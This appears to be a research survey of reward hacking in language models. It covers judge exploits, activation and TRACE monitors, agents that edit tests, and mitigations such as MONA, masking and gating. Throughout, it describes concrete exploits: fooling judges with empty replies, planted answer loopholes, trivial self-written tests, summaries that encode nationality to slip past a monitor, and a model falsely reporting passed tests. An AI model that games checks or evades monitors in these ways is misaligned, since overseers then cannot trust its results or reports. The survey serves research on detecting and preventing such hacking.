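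Most of the improvement, though, came from the ordinary examples, which reduced the 7B judge's average error rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. The added sentences reduced it further to 0.1 percent. This is surprising because the labels for the ordinary examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which was one of the easiest judges to fool. *Checking the Checkers* suggests that using verifiers that output only a score may also help. These resisted simple patterns that, in up to 77.9 percent of cases, fooled verifiers that write out their judgments.

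The experiment is often relevant to claims about opening tokens, but it tested openers as complete responses, not whether "Thought process:" makes a judge more lenient toward the wrong solution that follows. For some judges, the wording hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a single full stop on GSM8K 87.6 percent of the time and "Solution" 90.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o was more sensitive to wording, accepting the full stop 12.3 percent of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6 percent of the time.

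The exploit in the failed training run began with "Solution", as many good solutions do, so stopping may have been the decisive choice. The same may be true of the empty replies that process reward models wrongly scored highly. The exploit in the training run could therefore be classed as either an opening-token or a final-token exploit.

### Internal signals during reasoning

Another approach is to look for signs of hacking in a model's internal activations as it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this with Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of responses that game a stated scoring method. They trained four more versions on mixtures containing 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hacking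 examples.

The monitor reads the activations (internal numerical states) in the model's last four layers. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that a token came from the hacking version. Wilhelm and colleagues trained the classifiers only on the two unmixed versions and used the mixed versions to test whether the classifiers would work on new models.

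The signal, averaged over a whole response, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of which responses were hacks. For the mixed and hacking versions, the F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of hacks that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

The study measured how the signal changed during reasoning by having the models write chains of thought of about 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens and averaging the probabilities over blocks of 64 tokens.

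| Model | Signal during the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Llama | High early, then fading |
| Qwen | Rising toward the end |
| Falcon, 5 or 10 percent hacking examples | Rising late |
| Falcon, higher shares of hacking examples | More even throughout |

Each model's pattern was similar across lengths. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that hacking signals often emerge early and persist, but the results for Qwen and some versions of Falcon fit that conclusion poorly. All three models learned from the same datasets, so the differences between them are evidence against a general rule about where hacking appears.

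The profiles also don't show where hacking is caused. The classifiers learned to distinguish two fine-tuned versions of a model, and every token from the hacking version counted as hacking, even harmless words in sensible sentences. The late rise in Qwen could mean that it hacks late, or that the two versions write more differently toward the end. The monitor covered only the reasoning in these tests, so the profiles can't show whether the signal was stronger in the final answer.

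How a model learned to hack may also affect where the hacking appears in a response. According to the paper's main text, the models learned from written examples of hacking, not by discovering a flaw in a reward through reinforcement learning, although an appendix says that the fine-tuning used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Learning by imitation could spread signs of hacking over the whole response, because the examples show the model what every token should be. A model that discovers an exploit through reinforcement learning might change only the tokens that earn the reward.

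### How soon the reward is secured

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned hacks through reinforcement learning. Their method, TRACE, cuts a model's reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how often the answer earns the proxy reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this rate plotted against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to use.

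If a hacking model's forced answers earn the reward 90 percent of the time at every cut, its TRACE score is 0.9. If an honest model's forced answers never earn the reward until 80 percent of the way through and always earn it after that, its score is 0.2. Wang and colleagues flag a response as hacked if it scores higher than the original model's average.

To create models that hack, the researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. In one mathematics version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In one coding version, any program containing the word "else" earned the full reward.

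With the ID loophole, the model's reasoning could look like an honest attempt. On a problem about triangles in a cube, it first reached a wrong result and switched to the number from the ID only in the last lines, where a reader would see the hack. But when the test interrupted the model early, the model already gave the number from the ID.

The negative-number loophole showed an even clearer difference between the written reasoning and the results of cutting it short. In a problem about arranging books, the model reasoned its way to 115,200 and then answered −115,200. The minus sign in the final answer was the only visible trace of the hack, but answers were already negative when the test cut the reasoning short.

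The model may have learned to put a minus sign in front of whatever answer it writes, which is a simpler explanation than a decision to cheat near the beginning. TRACE makes the model answer earlier than usual, so the minus sign appears earlier too. If so, the exploit belongs to the final tokens, even though the model can use it at any time. TRACE measures how early the model can collect the reward, which is not necessarily where the response goes wrong.

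This makes TRACE more useful for detecting hacks than for locating them. In one mathematics comparison using the ID loophole, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. In the corresponding coding comparison, TRACE scored 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1.

The TRACE test relies on the loophole being easier than the task, as it was for the loopholes Wang and colleagues planted. It works less well for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess early without any loophole, and for models that keep reasoning after they have found the answer. The smallest coding model stopped reasoning once it had learned the "else" trick, which left no reasoning for the test to cut short. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack only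 after completing their reasoning.

### When agents turn to gaming the tests

The timing of reward hacking is easier to observe when a language model works as an agent, because the agent takes separate actions such as editing a file or running a test. Most such studies observe agents after training, so the proxy is the test or score the agent is trying to pass.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 runs in which agents had cheated on research tasks without being told to. The researchers looked for the first step in each run that showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation, and found one in 51 runs. The median first step came 71 percent of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 fell in the final third, compared with the 17 expected from an even spread. In 27 runs, cheating followed something the agent had come across,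 such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring rule. In the other 24, it first appeared in the agent's recorded reasoning.

These percentages may make cheating seem to happen later than it did. An agent that cheats successfully has little reason to continue, so the run tends to end soon afterward. If it cheats at step 15 and submits at step 20, the cheating comes 75 percent of the way through the run, even though Huang and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps. The first visible sign can also come after the agent has started to look for a shortcut.

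*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports the onset of hacking, by which it means the training step at which hacking begins. On one dataset, hacking began around step 116 when the judge favoured certain words and around step 478 when it favoured self-praise. These figures don't show where in a response the favoured words or self-praise appeared.

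Repeated failure may explain why agents often cheat late. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal that a task was going badly. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating, and used the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of story as the signal. It grew stronger when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, but not when they told it that the tests had taken more seconds to run.

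Agents then worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which they could pass only by cheating. In runs where Qwen3.6-27B cheated, the signal rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs where it didn't cheat, the signal rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. The signal diverged between the two groups of runs about five turns before the edit. After the model cheated, the signal eventually dropped to 0.8 percent, close to its level on solvable tasks.

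The rise makes cheating more likely but doesn't determine when it happens. In 73 percent of the runs without cheating, the signal reached the level at which other runs cheated. A fixed threshold would therefore give many false alarms.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed the signal directly. On a task where Qwen cheated 97 percent of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced the rate to 39 percent. On another task, adding the same amount increased cheating from 41 to 87 percent. The model recognized the contradictory tests in both cases, but with less of the signal it kept trying honest fixes for longer. These results are better evidence that the signal causes cheating than its rise alone. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating but also damaged the model's judgment. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had failed.

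An Anthropic study linked failing software tests to an internal signal for desperation. In one example, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The Decoder reports that the signal rose over several failed attempts before Claude found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Strengthening the desperation signal increased cheating, and strengthening a signal for calm reduced it. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, subtracting the signal for a task going badly reduced cheating more than subtracting one for desperation.

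The signal doesn't always build up gradually. When GPT-OSS-20B worked on programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer, the signal was high throughout the runs that ended in cheating, and equally high in honest failures. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal built up on the contradictory tests but not on a business assignment where the model could copy a competitor's work. Most of the runs that cheated on that assignment did so after at most one rejection, although the instructions were unclear about whether the model was allowed to open the competitor's file.

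An agent's earlier experience can also change when it hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and a hidden file that contained the answer. The three models that cheated often played several games before they first read the file. After that, they almost always cheated again.

Some attempts to cheat on very long coding tasks take 30 to 40 steps or more. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes several, including one that tampered with the script that builds the program. Attempts to cheat used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. None of the agents submitted an exploit that earned the reward, so these runs can't show when successful cheating begins on tasks this long.

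## What do masking and discounting achieve in language models?

Developers can limit which parts of a response or task a reward reinforces. Three methods have each prevented reward hacking in at least one experiment, but they address different exploits. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, which removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps. Masks leave chosen tokens out of the update, which can stop training from reinforcing a trick in those tokens. Gates reward good reasoning only when the final answer or program passes, so a model can't raise its reasoning score with programs that fail. Much of the other work on crediting particular tokens aims to speed up learning rather than reduce hacking.

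### Cutting off later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed their method for exploits that need at least two steps, neither of which is enough by itself. For example, an agent might write easy tests for its own program and then write a program that does nothing but pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the first step because it leads to a high reward at the second. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step only on

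immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

MONA can remove the incentive for an exploit even if the overseer doesn't recognize it. Suppose the overseer checks whether tests are correct but not whether they cover enough cases, so easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1. The program then earns 1.0 with the easy tests and 0.7 with the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 1.1 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases, so training doesn't favour easy tests, though it doesn't discourage them either.

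### MONA in three environments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests, and the program's main reward was the share of tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, so the program could pass by returning the list unchanged.

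MONA's agent earned a lower proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, but only the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to use it regularly. However, the prompt told the model it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, which Farquhar and colleagues think affected what it explored.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while their finances matched it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Correct decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

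The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Changing only the nationality sharply lowered its score. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the first agent as evading the monitor, but the agent still didn't mention nationality when they accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment is still good evidence that later rewards shaped the summaries, because the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision reached the summary.

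The third experiment used a small grid world without a language model. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's released data and adds a test in which trained classifiers provided the approval.

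| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat.

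Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. MONA can therefore train away the exploit as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### Why a lower discount is not enough

MONA's short-sighted training amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 between steps. Reducing γ by less leaves the incentive to cheat in place, as the earlier example shows.

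| Discount γ | Credit for easy tests | Credit for thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Easy tests earn more reward at any discount above 0. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, could also enlarge the smaller differences again.

Setting the discount to 0 removes any reward a step would earn for helping later steps, and approval replaces that guidance. In the grid world, agents without approval had to look further ahead before they could learn the task at all.

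Between these extremes, developers can use a fixed horizon, which counts rewards for a set number of future steps and ignores the rest. A discount reduces the weight of rewards gradually, so distant ones still count a little. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons tended to improve performance but made hacking more common. When blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could be trained with a longer horizon without learning to cheat. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the exploit takes, which developers usually won't know in advance.

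In MONA's language experiments, each step is a whole turn, such as writing a set of tests. A discount within a single response applies to tokens instead. It gives more weight to tokens nearer the reward, so it would weaken training on the opening of a long response but barely reduce the reinforcement of a reward exploit in the last few lines.

### Exploits that MONA misses, and what it costs

MONA can't stop an exploit that the agent completes within one step, because there is no later reward to cut off. In the programming experiment, for example, an agent could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Flattering a user by agreeing with their false belief is also a single-step exploit, as are the empty replies that fooled judges and process reward models.

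Smaller steps would help only if the overseer could judge each one reliably, which process reward models often fail to do.

The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though it was trained on only one step at a time. It had learned to influence the frozen model's decision instead of its own later one.

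Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, without using its actual outcome. This rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps. It also seems to rule out a common way to train process reward models, which labels a reasoning step by finishing the solution several times and checking the answers.

MONA's drawback is that it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of Go between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. They prove that MONA can match the best possible strategy if the overseer's approval perfectly predicts that strategy's future rewards. If the approval instead predicts the rewards of an expert's strategy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimization. In January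 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm.

### Training on the uncertain tokens

Standard training with verifiable rewards gives every token in a response the same credit, as *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, instead trained only on the tokens where the model was most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

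H = −(the sum of p log p over all possible next tokens),

where p is a token's probability. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, the entropy is about 0.06. If two tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.69.

Of more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning generated by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens, where the model was uncertain, were often words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however" or "suppose". Low-entropy tokens mostly finished words, formulas or pieces of code.

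Updating only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens, instead of all of them, raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 66.6 to 70.7 percent. Qwen3-14B improved from 61.4 to 64.4 percent, and Qwen3-8B hardly changed. Training Qwen3-8B on only the other four fifths gave much worse results.

Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy, response length and entropy, but not reward hacking. The higher accuracy on the tests makes severe hacking unlikely. But the reward came from comparing answers with known solutions, which may have left little to exploit. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the mask would do with a weaker reward.

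Masking low-entropy tokens could prevent a model from learning a trick or fail to, depending on where the trick begins. If the trick begins with a token that has a 1 percent chance, at a point where another token has nearly all the remaining probability, the entropy is low and the mask would keep training from reinforcing the trick's first token. But if it begins where the model is about equally likely to check its work or stop, the mask would let the full update through. Once the model almost always stopped, the entropy would fall and the mask would remove that token from training, but the model would already have learned the trick.

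### Other ways to vary credit within a response

Several methods from 2026 tie credit more closely to position. *R³L* (2026) has an agent retry a task from a pivotal turn and masks the turns that both attempts share. Without the mask, a failed first attempt and a successful second one would push the credit for those shared turns in opposite directions, which would mostly add noise to training.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* has the model find its own mistake in a wrong solution, return to that step and write several new continuations. This method consistently outperformed GRPO on reasoning tests. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) adds penalties for individual lines of code and spreads them over tokens with a linearly declining weight. Its main experiments measure learning speed and the quality of web apps. More precise credit can help a model learn good steps faster, but it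 can also help the model learn exploits faster if the reward is flawed.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) targets hacking directly, but it discounts credit by response instead of by position. In its coding tasks, the model could rewrite the tests that judged its program. It first tried this and failed, then returned to solving the problems honestly, and later learned to rewrite the tests successfully. The method uses the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly a response resembles a shortcut, then shrinks that response's advantage. This suppressed the hacking, but it doesn't show which tokens were responsible.

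### Masking the final answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a position-based mask. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems without using the known answers. A common way to do this is majority voting, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. A model can increase this reward by solving problems more reliably or by giving the same answer regardless of the question.

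Under majority voting, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. The models eventually gave the same answer to entire batches of problems, and almost none of the answers were correct. Because the proxy is agreement and the gold score is accuracy, this was a clear case of reward hacking.

Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, masks the tokens of the final answer and trains only on the reasoning and formatting. Each solution's reward depends on the share of votes its answer gets, so less common answers can also receive some reward. To make the vote more reliable, the model also compares pairs of its solutions, and the answers it gives after each comparison count as extra votes. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability.

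| Model | Majority voting | OM-GRPO without the mask | OM-GRPO | Training on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Ye and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for baselines that later collapsed, so the averages make majority voting look safer than it was. In longer runs of ten epochs, OM-GRPO remained stable and its results stayed close to those of training on known answers, but it collapsed when only the mask was removed.

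Training remained stable when the answer tokens received 25 percent of their usual credit, gradually got worse at 50 percent and quickly collapsed at 75 percent. Under majority voting, the model's probabilities for answer tokens also moved away from the original model's much faster than those for reasoning tokens. Together, these results are strong evidence that updates to the answer tokens caused the collapse.

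This experiment is better evidence for exploitation in the final tokens than attacks on reward models are, because it changed only how the model was trained on those tokens. But the reward was unusually easy to exploit there, since it depended almost entirely on the answer. A judge that scores the whole response can be exploited in many other places.

The runs also weren't matched on agreement, so part of the mask's effect may have been to delay the collapse. Accuracy was high over ten epochs, so delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OM-GRPO's main tests used models of up to 7 billion parameters. A stronger starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, avoided the immediate collapse under majority voting but still got worse late in training.

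### Why a mask does not isolate a stage

Masking a token removes its direct update, but the model's behaviour at that token can still change because the same weights produce every token. Training on the reasoning, for example, also affects how the model writes its answer.

Training can change how often a model gives an answer even if the model's way of choosing an answer after each line of reasoning stays the same. Suppose a wrong answer earns the reward, and the model gives it 90 percent of the time after one line of reasoning and 10 percent of the time after another. If the model uses each line half the time, the wrong answer appears in 50 percent of responses. If training raises the first line's share to 90 percent, the wrong answer appears in 82 percent, even though the answer's own tokens never received an update.

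Ye and colleagues looked for a similar shift and found no sign that the reasoning in each group was becoming uniform. Perhaps masking the answer was enough because repeating a short answer was much easier to learn than reasoning that led to it. Masking the answer would not prevent an exploit that relies mainly on persuasive but faulty reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that penalizing bad behaviour only in a model's output can still lead the model to conceal that behaviour in its reasoning. One reason is that harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Masking the reasoning tokens would prevent this direct reinforcement, but the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training on the output could still change the reasoning.

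*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines how updates spread between prompts when a checker accepts some wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer passes on 40 percent of a set of similar prompts. While the model's overall pass rate is 30 percent, this answer does better than average, so training makes it more common, even on prompts where it fails. If that rate reaches 60 percent, the answer does worse than average, and training makes it less common. Shared weights can therefore spread an exploit or help remove it. The result concerns prompts, but updates at one token could affect other tokens in a similar way.

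Separating the weights isolates reward hacking better than separating the tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines reward hacking to an adapter, a small set of added weights, and removes the adapter before deployment. In small test environments, this left less hacking than penalizing or discarding responses a monitor flagged, and the model still improved at its intended task. In one environment, the penalty taught the model to keep writing "indeed", the one intensifier the monitor didn't detect.

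### Paying for reasoning only when the program passes

A gate uses the final result to decide whether a process reward counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply one to programming, in a method that an earlier version of the paper called Posterior-GRPO. The model writes its reasoning and then a program, and receives

format reward + outcome + (outcome × reasoning score).

The outcome is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A reward model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1.

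The gate matters most on problems that the model can't yet solve. If every program in a group fails, training without the gate favours the response with the highest reasoning score, so the model learns to write reasoning that the reward model scores highly. With the gate, failed programs in the correct format all get the same reward, so none has an advantage. When every program passes, differences in the reasoning scores still give the model something to learn from.

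Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with and without the gate. Without it, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while programming performance stagnated. With it, the score rose gradually and performance improved steadily. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked better than no gate but worse than the strict gate, perhaps because it still rewarded the reasoning behind programs that failed some tests.

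The gated model averaged 58.5 percent on four programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9 percent for a model trained on outcomes alone and 50.4 percent for the original model. On three mathematics tests, a gated version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a version trained without the reasoning score.

These gains came from a fairly weak reward model, which picked the better reasoning in 62.6 percent of 219 test pairs. Liu and colleagues caution that this kind of accuracy may not predict how useful a reward model is in training. The programming results also can't show whether the model being trained exploited the reasoning score among programs that passed, where the gate does not prevent this.

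A gate also depends on the check that opens it. If the agent in MONA's programming experiment had trained with a gate based on tests it wrote itself, trivial tests would have opened the gate. Farquhar and colleagues keep outcomes out of the approval because an agent may manipulate them, while Fan and colleagues rely on outcomes because their tests are harder to exploit than a reward model. A gate is therefore better suited to tasks with a check that the model can't influence, and MONA to tasks where the model's earlier steps can corrupt the check.
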